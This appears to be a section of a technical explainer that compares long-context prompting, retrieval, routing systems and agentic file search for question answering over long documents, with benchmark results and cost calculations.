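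Better indexing can cost far more than basic indexing. Anthropic's method for adding context to chunks sends the whole document to a language model once for every chunk. For the compressor manual, that is 80,000 tokens sent about 600 times, or 48 million tokens. With Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens, this would cost about $48 without caching and about $5 with it. Embedding the plain chunks costs less than a cent. Caching makes this kind of retrieval affordable, although it is often presented as a reason to drop retrieval.

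Updating a few documents is cheap, but switching to a new embedding model requires re-embedding the whole collection, because the old embeddings aren't comparable with the new ones. The computing cost is low, but somebody has to check that search still works as well as before.

For a small collection, people's time is probably the largest cost, and none of these studies measured it. Suppose that building and testing a search system takes $4,000 of an engineer's time. At the prices Hamilton and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini, search saves about $0.18 per question compared with uncached long context, so it would pay for itself after about 22,000 questions. If the manuals were cached for every long-context question, search would save only about $0.012 per question and would need about 330,000 questions to pay for itself. The staff of a workshop with three machines may never ask that many,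 but a large customer service department could within weeks.

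## Can a system combine the two or choose between them?

Long context and retrieval fail on different questions, so a system that always picked the better one would beat either alone. In the machine-manual test by Hamilton and colleagues, at least one of long context and semantic search was right in 81% of question-model pairs, compared with 73% for long context alone. Only 16% of the pairs needed the full manuals, so perfect choices would also have kept costs low. A real system can't always choose correctly, but it can predict which approach is more likely to succeed on each question, which is called routing. Other systems combine the approaches by retrieving whole documents, or by cutting a document down before the model reads it.

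### Self-Route: search first, read everything if that fails

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) found that the two approaches often gave identical answers and introduced Self-Route, a router based on that overlap. The model first receives the question and five retrieved chunks, with an instruction to write "unanswerable" if the chunks do not contain the answer. If it writes "unanswerable", the system asks again with the full text. Otherwise, the system accepts the answer.

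| Model | Questions settled from chunks | Tokens used, relative to full text | Score, chunks only | Score, Self-Route | Score, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8% | 38.4% | 37.3 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 61.4% | 32.6 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.1% | 38.9% | 30.3 | 35.3 | 32.1 |

Gemini's score fell by about three points with 62% fewer tokens, while GPT-4o's score did not fall with 39% fewer. The paper also gives higher figures for Gemini, including a 65% cost saving in its introduction. A later section says that chunks were enough to answer 82% of the questions, but that figure covers only the seven datasets with shorter texts.

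GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent improvement is doubtful. About half of it comes from MuSiQue, where the model scored 16.4 with chunks, 17.9 with the full text and 34.4 with Self-Route. A router that picks one of two existing answers cannot score more than the sum of the two methods' scores, which is 34.3, so something else must have differed between the runs.

Self-Route has the model read the retrieved chunks for every question, including those it then answers from the full text. On the seven datasets with shorter texts, five chunks alone took 17% as many tokens as the full text. Using ten chunks instead of five raised Gemini's score with Self-Route from 43.3 to 44.4, but raised token use from 39% to 54% of the full text. With fifty chunks, token use reached 103%, more than sending the full text every time.

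### Confident answers from partial evidence

Self-Route can correct only the failures that the model detects. If a search of the compressor manual misses the note about dusty air, the model will probably answer the quarry question with "500 hours", so the system won't open the full manual.

Gemini's results show how much this can lower accuracy. On 229 multiple-choice questions about very long texts, it scored 85.6% with the full text and 76.9% with Self-Route. The two methods can differ only on the 143 questions that Self-Route settled from chunks. Accepting those answers therefore lost about 20 correct ones, or one in seven. GPT-4o settled fewer of the questions from chunks (47%, compared with Gemini's 62%), and its score did not fall. However, many of the texts were too long for GPT-4o's window, so its full-text score was easier to match.

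The model can also decline to answer when the retrieved text contains the answer. In an example from LaRA, the question was when darkness fell on April 2, and a retrieved chunk gave the time as five minutes before seven. The model still wrote "unanswerable", so the system processed the whole novel and got the same time that was in the chunk.

Questions with no answer in the documents are harder to handle. When a model correctly abstains after reading the retrieved chunks, the system tries again with the full text because it has no way to distinguish a correct abstention from a failed search. The second attempt requires more computation and may introduce errors, since the 2024 models tested in LaRA abstained less reliably when given whole documents.

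Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, replaced the model's own verdict with a measure of its uncertainty. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Their system averages the entropy of these probabilities over the first 30 tokens of the answer:

*H* = −(1/30) Σ Σ *P*(*w*) log *P*(*w*), summed over the 30 positions and all possible tokens *w*.

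Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are plausible. If the entropy *H* exceeded 1.2, the system discarded the answer and sent the full text to a long-context model. A small classifier also sent questions about a whole document directly to that model. On parts of LongBench v2, the system sent 18.2% of questions to the long-context model and scored 56.9%, compared with 58.4% for always using the full text and 41.2% for retrieval alone. The average cost per question fell from $0.082 to $0.024.

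Some of that gap in accuracy may come from the difference between the models, because Llama 4 Maverick answered from the chunks and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full text. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. It might not catch the wrong answer about the filter either, since a model that reads "500 hours" in a table is unlikely to be uncertain.

### Deciding before the search

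In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between the two approaches before any search. Their router, Pre-Route, receives the question, the task type, and the document's title, type, length and opening lines. It also receives the search settings, the name of the answering model and whether the document fits in that model's context window.

The prompt takes the router through six considerations:

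1. what kind of question and document these are
2. whether the evidence is probably in one place or scattered
3. whether the document fits in the window
4. whether a search for names, dates or other keywords could find the answer
5. how well the answering model handles long inputs
6. which approach is more efficient

The router then reviews its reasoning and decides. It should choose long context only if the document fits and the question requires combining sections that a search would probably miss. If in doubt, it should choose retrieval.

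In one example, the question is "Why does Stella repeatedly think that their father will 'kill' Miles?" The retrieved chunks showed that Miles had been expelled from school and that his father would be angry. Self-Route accepted an answer based on these chunks, but the answer left out the earlier expulsions and the family's high expectations. Pre-Route treated the word "repeatedly" as a sign that the evidence was scattered, so it sent the model the whole story.

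The table shows results with Qwen3-235B as the router. The percentages in brackets are the share of questions for which each system used the full text. On LaRA, a model graded answers from 1 to 4.

| Benchmark and answering model | Retrieval | Self-Route | Pre-Route | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.38 | 3.36 (31%) | 3.47 (27%) | 3.44 |
| LaRA, Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 3.33 | 3.34 (34%) | 3.43 (27%) | 3.51 |
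| LaRA, Qwen-Max | 3.20 | 3.28 (37%) | 3.31 (23%) | 3.36 |
| LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 54% (35%) | 55% (40%) | 53% |
| LongBench v2, Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 45% | 50% (47%) | 50% (38%) | 52% |
| LongBench v2, Qwen-Max | 44% | 46% (50%) | 47% (39%) | 48% |

On LaRA, Pre-Route gave better answers than Self-Route with all three models and used the full text less often. On LongBench v2, the two scored within a point of each other, a difference of at most about five of the 503 questions. Chen and colleagues finalized their prompt on LaRA's training questions, so LongBench v2 better indicates how Pre-Route would do on new material. Pre-Route's main advantage there was lower cost, but it had no cost advantage with DeepSeek-R1.

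The paper's main measure, routing accuracy, counts retrieval as the correct choice whenever retrieval does at least as well as long context, so it favors the cheaper method when the two tie. On LaRA, with Qwen3-235B answering, Pre-Route scored 67% and Self-Route 52%, but a system that always used retrieval would have scored 60%.

A router that decides in advance can misjudge the question. The quarry question asks for a single number, so Pre-Route would probably choose retrieval, and it would not check afterwards whether the retrieved chunks included the note on page 163. On LaRA's comparison questions, where long context has its largest advantage over retrieval, Pre-Route did no better than Self-Route, scoring 3.40 against 3.41.

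Small models make a different mistake. Given the same prompt, Qwen3-1.7B often chose the full text for simple questions because the document was long or technical. These choices made up 74% of its errors on questions the large router got right. The researchers then trained the small model on the large models' reasoning, keeping only examples with the correct decision. With DeepSeek-R1 answering on LaRA, the trained router scored 3.51 and sent on 21% of the questions, slightly better than the large one.

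### The average cost of a routed system

Let *S* be the cost of answering from search results, *F* the cost of answering from the full text, and *p* the share of questions sent to the full text. Self-Route pays for the search every time, so its average cost is

*S* + *p* × *F*.

A system that decides first pays *R* for the decision and then for only one approach:

*R* + *p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *S*.

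With GPT-5.4 mini, Hamilton and colleagues paid about $0.186 per question for the full manuals and $0.007 for semantic search. If Self-Route sent on 23% of the questions, as it did with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average would be

$0.007 + 0.23 × $0.186 ≈ $0.050.

A thousand questions would cost $50 instead of $186. The next table applies the same prices to other shares.

| Share sent to the full text | Average cost per question | Saving |
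|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.026 | 86% |
| 23% | $0.050 | 73% |
| 43% (as with GPT-4o) | $0.087 | 53% |
| 100% | $0.193 | −4% |

Choosing a method before trying retrieval makes little difference to cost unless it changes *p*, the share of questions sent to the long-context model. If *p* stays the same, choosing first is cheaper than Self-Route only when the decision costs less than *p* times the cost of Self-Route's first step. In the test by Chen and colleagues, that step cost $0.00076, so with *p* at 30% the decision would have to cost less than $0.00023. The small router cost $0.00016 per decision and the large one $0.00107.

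Prefix caching can reverse the result. If the manuals are already in the cache, answering from the full text costs about $0.019 with GPT-5.4 mini, ignoring the charge for writing the cache. Sending every question to the cached manuals would cost less than half as much as a routed system that pays full price for the full text on 23% of questions. A routed system can use the cache too, which would lower its average cost to about $0.011. But it sends the full text less often, so the cache is more likely to expire between questions.

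### Searching for whole documents

Routing helps only when the full text fits in the window. A workshop with 300 manuals as long as the compressor's would have 24 million tokens of text. The software can instead search for the right manual and give the model all of it, including page 163.

*LongRAG* tested retrieval with long units of text in 2024. It treated any document longer than about 4,000 tokens as a single unit and combined shorter, linked Wikipedia pages into groups of about that size. This reduced 22 million passages to 600,000 units. A group of linked pages can contain both facts that a multi-hop question needs.

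When the researchers embedded each long unit as a whole, the top-ranked unit contained the answer only 23.4% of the time. This figure rose to 71.7% when they instead embedded 512-token chunks and scored each unit by its best chunk, though they also changed the embedding model. The system therefore searches with short chunks but returns the long units that contain them.

Finding answers took more tokens with long units than with short passages. On Natural Questions, eight groups contained the answer 88.5% of the time and took about 50,000 tokens, while 100 short passages contained it 89.9% of the time and took 14,000. But the model answered better with long units. On QASPER's research papers, one whole paper gave an F1 score of 26.3, compared with 22.6 for 100 passages of 200 tokens. On MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about documents from several fields, five whole documents scored 57.5 and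 100 passages scored 51.3.

Adding more documents eventually lowered scores here as well. On QASPER, using ten papers as input gave a score of 21.6, lower than using the short passages. Inputs of around 30,000 tokens generally worked best with 2024 models, and newer models can probably use more.

### Selecting from a text that would fit

If long inputs distract a model, leaving out irrelevant sections might improve its answers even when all the text fits in its context window. In October 2026, *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (Xu, Liao and colleagues) tested this with a system called TreeFuse.

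First, a small model reads the whole document once and divides it into a tree of sections and subsections, which is reused for every later question. For each section, the model writes a title, a summary and a few facts, and copies the words that mark where the section begins so that software can locate the original text.

When a question arrives, the small model rates each section's relevance from 0 to 10 using these descriptions. A separate keyword search finds the best-matching sentences or paragraphs and selects the sections that contain them. TreeFuse keeps every section that either method selects.

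It then adds the sections above each selected one in the tree. For example, if it selects a subsection on dusty air, it also includes the heading and introduction of the chapter on operating conditions, but not that chapter's other subsections. The summaries are used only to select sections, and the answering model receives the original text of the included sections in document order.

The test used four models from 2026: Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3. The scores are averages over the four, in F1 for the first three datasets and percentage correct for LaRA.

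| Dataset | Full text | TreeFuse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | 49.26 | 50.25 | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 69.51 | 71.23 | 1.72 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 70.63 | 73.09 | 2.46 |
| LaRA, 32,000 tokens | 80.17 | 80.59 | 0.42 |

Over the first three datasets, TreeFuse gained an average of 1.72 points with 58.55% less text. This is a small gain, equivalent to three or four more fully correct answers per 200-question dataset. More than half of the gain came from Kimi-K2.6, and without that model the average is about 1.0. In repeated runs, the 95% intervals for TreeFuse and the full text overlapped on every dataset except 2WikiMultihopQA. Those intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same questions, so the uncertainty about new questions is larger.

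The texts were also short, averaging about 5,000 to 13,500 tokens in the first three datasets and 29,000 in LaRA, so the result provides little evidence about inputs that nearly fill a million-token window. It is good evidence that a system can remove half of a text without making answers worse, but weak evidence that doing so improves them.

Keeping the structure seems to matter. With Qwen3.8-Max on the two multi-hop datasets, TreeFuse averaged 81.1 and the full text 79.9. A version without the tree's levels scored 77.5, although it also selected somewhat different text. But simpler methods can come close. Provence, an existing program that deletes irrelevant sentences, did worse than the full text at its standard setting. At a more cautious setting, it kept 36% of the text and averaged 63.3 over the three datasets, compared with 63.1 for the full text and 64.9 for TreeFuse.

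The 58.55% refers only to what the answering model reads. For each HotpotQA question, the small model read about 48,000 tokens to build the tree and select sections, which saved the answering model about 9,000. This saves money only if the answering model's input costs at least 5.4 times as much per token as the small model's. On LaRA the threshold was lower, about 1.7, because each tree served 14 questions on average. These thresholds leave out the cost of the small model's output. They also assume that the whole document would be billed at the answering model's full input price, but a cached document would cost much less.

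## What changes when the model searches and reads files itself?

In selective reading, the model chooses which text to read, instead of a router or search program choosing for it. The documents stay in files, and the model uses tools to search them and open parts of them. It searches by keyword or embedding, opens a promising passage, notes what it found, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough evidence to answer.

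For the quarry question, the model might first search the compressor manual for "intake filter" and find the 500-hour interval on page 41. It might then search for "dust" and "sand" and find the note on page 163 that halves all service intervals. It could then answer "250 hours" after reading roughly two of the manual's 200 pages. But it might not run the second search, in which case it would answer "500 hours", as it would after a poor retrieval step.

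Tang and colleagues distinguish this approach from ordinary RAG by who controls the search. In ordinary RAG, the developer decides in advance when the system searches, while here the model decides whether to search, for what and how often. A single retrieval step can use only the question, but a model that searches repeatedly can use what it has just read to choose its next search, such as a company name that the question didn't mention. The model also reads far fewer distractors than it would with long-context prompting, but it may never open the page it needs.

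### Nvidia's seven long-input benchmarks

In November 2026, Belcak and colleagues tested selective reading with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They describe the baseline as giving each model the full input. For selective reading, each model received only the question and a list of files. It searched the files with command-line tools, mainly grep, which prints every line containing a given word or pattern. It read them with a separate command that returned at most 8,000 characters at a time.

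When a conversation neared a set length, usually 12,000 tokens, the model wrote a handover note and continued in a new conversation that contained only the task and the note. This is called compaction, and the models did it once or not at all on a typical question.

One question required translating a sentence from Kalamang, the task Google uses to show what long context windows can do. The model searched the roughly million-character grammar for a word from the sentence and read 36 lines around a match.

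Compared with the baseline, Opus 4.5's accuracy changed by −0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by +0.4 to +30.9 points, at an estimated 4 to 233 times lower cost. Three of the benchmarks, LongBench v2, AA-LCR and LOONG, use mostly real documents. LOONG has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or research papers. The selective scores below are for conversations of at most 16,000 tokens.

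| Document benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

The other four mostly plant facts or numbers in long texts.

| Planted-fact benchmark | Text length in tokens | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
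|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 16,000–500,000 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 256,000 and 500,000 | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 64,000–1 million | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| Counting-Stars | 4,000–128,000 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

### How much of the gain comes from texts that did not fit?

The largest gains are on texts that were too long for Opus 4.5 to read in full. Its context window holds 200,000 tokens, and every RULER text was longer. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts 1,050,000 tokens, but its baseline doesn't seem to have read everything either. BABILong's texts come in five lengths and average at least 250,000 tokens if each length is equally common, but the baseline used only about 126,000 input tokens per question with GPT-5.6 Sol and 131,000 with Opus 4.5.

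In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 99% of needles in texts of up to a million tokens, so it is more likely that the newer models never received the needles they missed than that they overlooked them. Belcak and colleagues do not report scores by text length, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from missing text.

Every Counting-Stars text fits in both models' context windows, and the average score on these texts rose by only 1.2 points for Opus 4.5 and 0.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of completely correct answers rose more, from 65.1% to 81.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 76.6% to 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

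On LongBench v2, the GPT-5.6 Sol baseline probably read the documents in steps too. It took in about 18,000 new tokens per question, although the documents run to about two million words. Most of its input was also reused from earlier calls, and a single call containing the whole document would have had nothing to reuse. If the baseline did read in steps, the near tie measures the effect of compaction, not of selective reading.

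AA-LCR texts average about 100,000 tokens, so missing text can't explain much of Opus 4.5's 19-point gain. But the baseline wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question, while the selective reader wrote about 3,000, including its commands and notes. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer than 100 tokens per question in the baseline and about 8,600 when reading selectively. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra reasoning, which a model with the whole text in its window could also do.

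The study is good evidence that a strong model can answer many questions about long documents with a small context window, but weak evidence that selective reading is more accurate than giving the same model the whole text and letting it reason. In Du, Hu and colleagues' test on novels, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with the whole book than with its own searches, though it could search at most eight times.

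Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from long context and that their results do not prove every task can be solved without it. They also attribute the perfect needle scores partly to shared wording between the needles and the questions.

The savings are smaller at the prices customers pay. The estimates assume that providers would charge 80% less for a 16,000-token window, based on what it costs to serve three open-weight models. At list prices, the saving falls from 233-fold to 70-fold on the needle test and from 13.6-fold to 2.7-fold for Opus 4.5 on LOONG. On LongBench v2, selective reading raised GPT-5.6 Sol's bill from $79.20 to $90.20. Except on LongBench v2, the baselines also had no discount for cached input. Such a discount would reduce the savings when users ask many questions about the same documents.

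### Recursive language models

Searching for a few passages doesn't help when the answer depends on every record, such as which supplier delivers late most often. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a method that can handle such questions. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python environment and gives the model only the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to inspect the text, split it up and call a language model on the pieces.

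For the supplier question, the code could loop through the records, ask a model whether each delivery was late, store the replies and count them. The main model never has to hold all the records in its context window, because it receives only a short part of the code's printed output.

The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls that processed pieces of the text. CodeQA asks about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions, each with 1,000 documents in this test. OOLONG requires sorting nearly every entry in a list into categories and combining the results, while OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. The table also includes OpenCode, a coding agent that had the text stored in files.

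| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 with the input in its window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5 and files | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
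| Recursive method, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its context window. OpenCode did about as well as the recursive method on the first two tasks, so access to files was enough there. On OOLONG, the recursive method with one level of calls led OpenCode by only four points, or two of 50 questions.

On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored almost nothing when given the whole text, even though the input takes up only about an eighth of its window. Letting the model process the text with code raised the score to 43.9, and adding model calls on pieces of the text raised it further. With only 20 questions, the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

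Zhang and colleagues warn that the cost of these calls can grow out of control. The typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but a few very expensive runs made the average higher. On OOLONG, runs with one level of calls averaged $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

Extra levels of calls can also lower accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex reasoning tasks, but a second level lowered accuracy. Using the method for simple searches also lowered accuracy. In one comparison, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

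### Keyword tools or embedding search?

An agent, meaning a model that chooses its own actions, can search with grep, embeddings or both. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared command-line tools such as grep with embedding search on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents in its full form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of questions correctly with embedding search, at a total cost of $1,440, and 80.0% with command-line tools, at a total cost of $1,016.

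The command-line version ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the other ran in the benchmark's own search program, so the two versions differed in more than their tools. The researchers also ran a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 of the questions.

| Tools | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked keyword search (BM25) | 32% | $0.053 |
| Embedding search | 45% | $0.050 |
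| Grep and file reading | 61% | $0.036 |
| Any shell command | 73% | $0.102 |

BM25 and grep both match words, but BM25 did worse than embedding search and grep did better, so keyword matching alone doesn't explain grep's lead. With command-line tools, the model can combine several conditions in one search, see the exact lines that match and read the surrounding text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 176 questions with these tools that it got wrong with embedding search. For 142 of those questions, embedding search had found at least one of the needed documents, and for 59 it had found all of them.

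Grep's advantage may not hold for larger collections. When Li and colleagues added unrelated documents to double the collection to 200,000, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 questions reached the call limit. They did not report how embedding search performed with the same additions.

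*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 116 questions about past conversations, each with a much smaller collection to search. When the search results went straight into the conversation, grep beat embedding search in all ten. When the software saved the results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search won in five. This change lowered GPT-5.4's score with grep in OpenAI's Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search itself was the same.

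Several details weaken the case for grep. The researchers' own agent software, which accounts for half the combinations, started every question with 15 results from embedding search, even in the grep runs. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% when a second experiment repeated the test with the full conversations. That difference is larger than most of those between the two search tools. Sen and colleagues do not claim that grep is better in general, since answers about conversations often depend on exact names, dates and numbers, which grep is well suited to finding.

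Which search method works better also depends on the kind of text. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compared single searches over collections of 10,000 documents, using a score that is 1 when the right document ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks second, and so on. Embedding search beat keyword search by 0.914 to 0.290 at finding code from a plain-English description. Keyword search led by 0.815 to 0.614 on science questions and by 0.549 to 0.495 on multi-hop questions. The embedding model read only the beginning of long documents, so the test understates how well embedding search can handle them.

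An agent can use both keyword search and embedding search. *A-RAG* (2026) gives its agent both tools and instructs it to limit each keyword to one to three words. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), embedding search first ranks the documents, and grep then searches the top-ranked ones in that order. This might help with collections too large for grep alone, because the model can narrow the search without first guessing the right word.

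### Stopping too early, poor queries and too many calls

An agent that decides when to stop searching may stop before it has found the evidence it needs. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for documentation that agents write, cites a test in which search agents trained by trial and error answered too early in 76.5% of runs. It also cites evidence that models may stop based on how many turns they have taken rather than whether they have found the decisive fact.

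A poor query can have the same effect. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that had to find mutations in the RNLS gene linked to protein deposits in the brain. It ran one reasonable keyword search, saw no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no evidence existed. It did not try synonyms or search for the gene and the condition separately.

Other agents keep searching after they have judged the results useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested several remedies on small models. Telling Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence made it stop sooner, but often too soon. When a search tool failed three times and then recovered, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Agents given a fixed number of searches stopped at the limit, whatever they had found. Adding a second search tool worked better, at least when the first one never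 recovered. Both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result.

Long searches can also produce unsupported answers. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 received a question that wrongly assumed the athlete Bo Jackson was currently on a team. After seven searches, it treated his role as a Chicago White Sox ambassador as team membership and answered on that basis.

Every search adds time and tokens. A second paper titled *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), from Nvidia and the University of Edinburgh, tested a model directing an embedding search over many steps. The ranking of the top ten results improved by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. But the average search took 107.4 seconds instead of 0.67 and used 764,100 input tokens, about three times the combined length of the three machine manuals in the test by Hamilton and colleagues. Much of that input may be the same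 conversation sent again at each step, which caching would make cheaper. *GrepSeek* (2026) reports that searching with command-line tools can take up to an hour per question with a large model, and describes training smaller models to do it instead.

Better instructions may prevent some of this waste. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) notes that standard coding agents may open too many files or too few. Its system gives the agent a written procedure, an overview of the files and a script for common reading tasks.

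### Citation quality

None of these experiments measured citation precision or recall. The closest evidence is a measure that Li and colleagues call localization, which is higher when the agent narrows a relevant document down to a smaller passage. If the document has *b* segments of equal length and the passage covers *a* of them, the score is

1 − log *a* / log *b*.

GPT-5.4 nano averaged 0.484 with command-line tools and 0.217 with embedding search. In a document of 100 segments, these scores correspond to passages of about 11 and 37 segments. Readers can check a shorter passage more quickly, but the score does not measure whether the passage supports the answer.

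On average, the same agent found 28% of the documents needed for a question, compared with 57% for embedding search. At that average, it can have found every needed document for at most 28 of the 100 questions, but it answered 73 correctly. At least 45 correct answers therefore lacked some of the listed evidence, although other documents may have contained the same facts. The paper also describes the 28% as the share of needed documents still in the conversation at the end, after the software had cleared older results. The agent may therefore have read some of the missing documents but no longer been able to cite them.

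Selective reading leaves a record that helps with checking citations. Grep can return the file name and line number of each match, and the software can log every passage the model opens. A developer can use the log to reject a citation to a passage the model never saw. Somebody still has to check whether the remaining cited passages support the answer.
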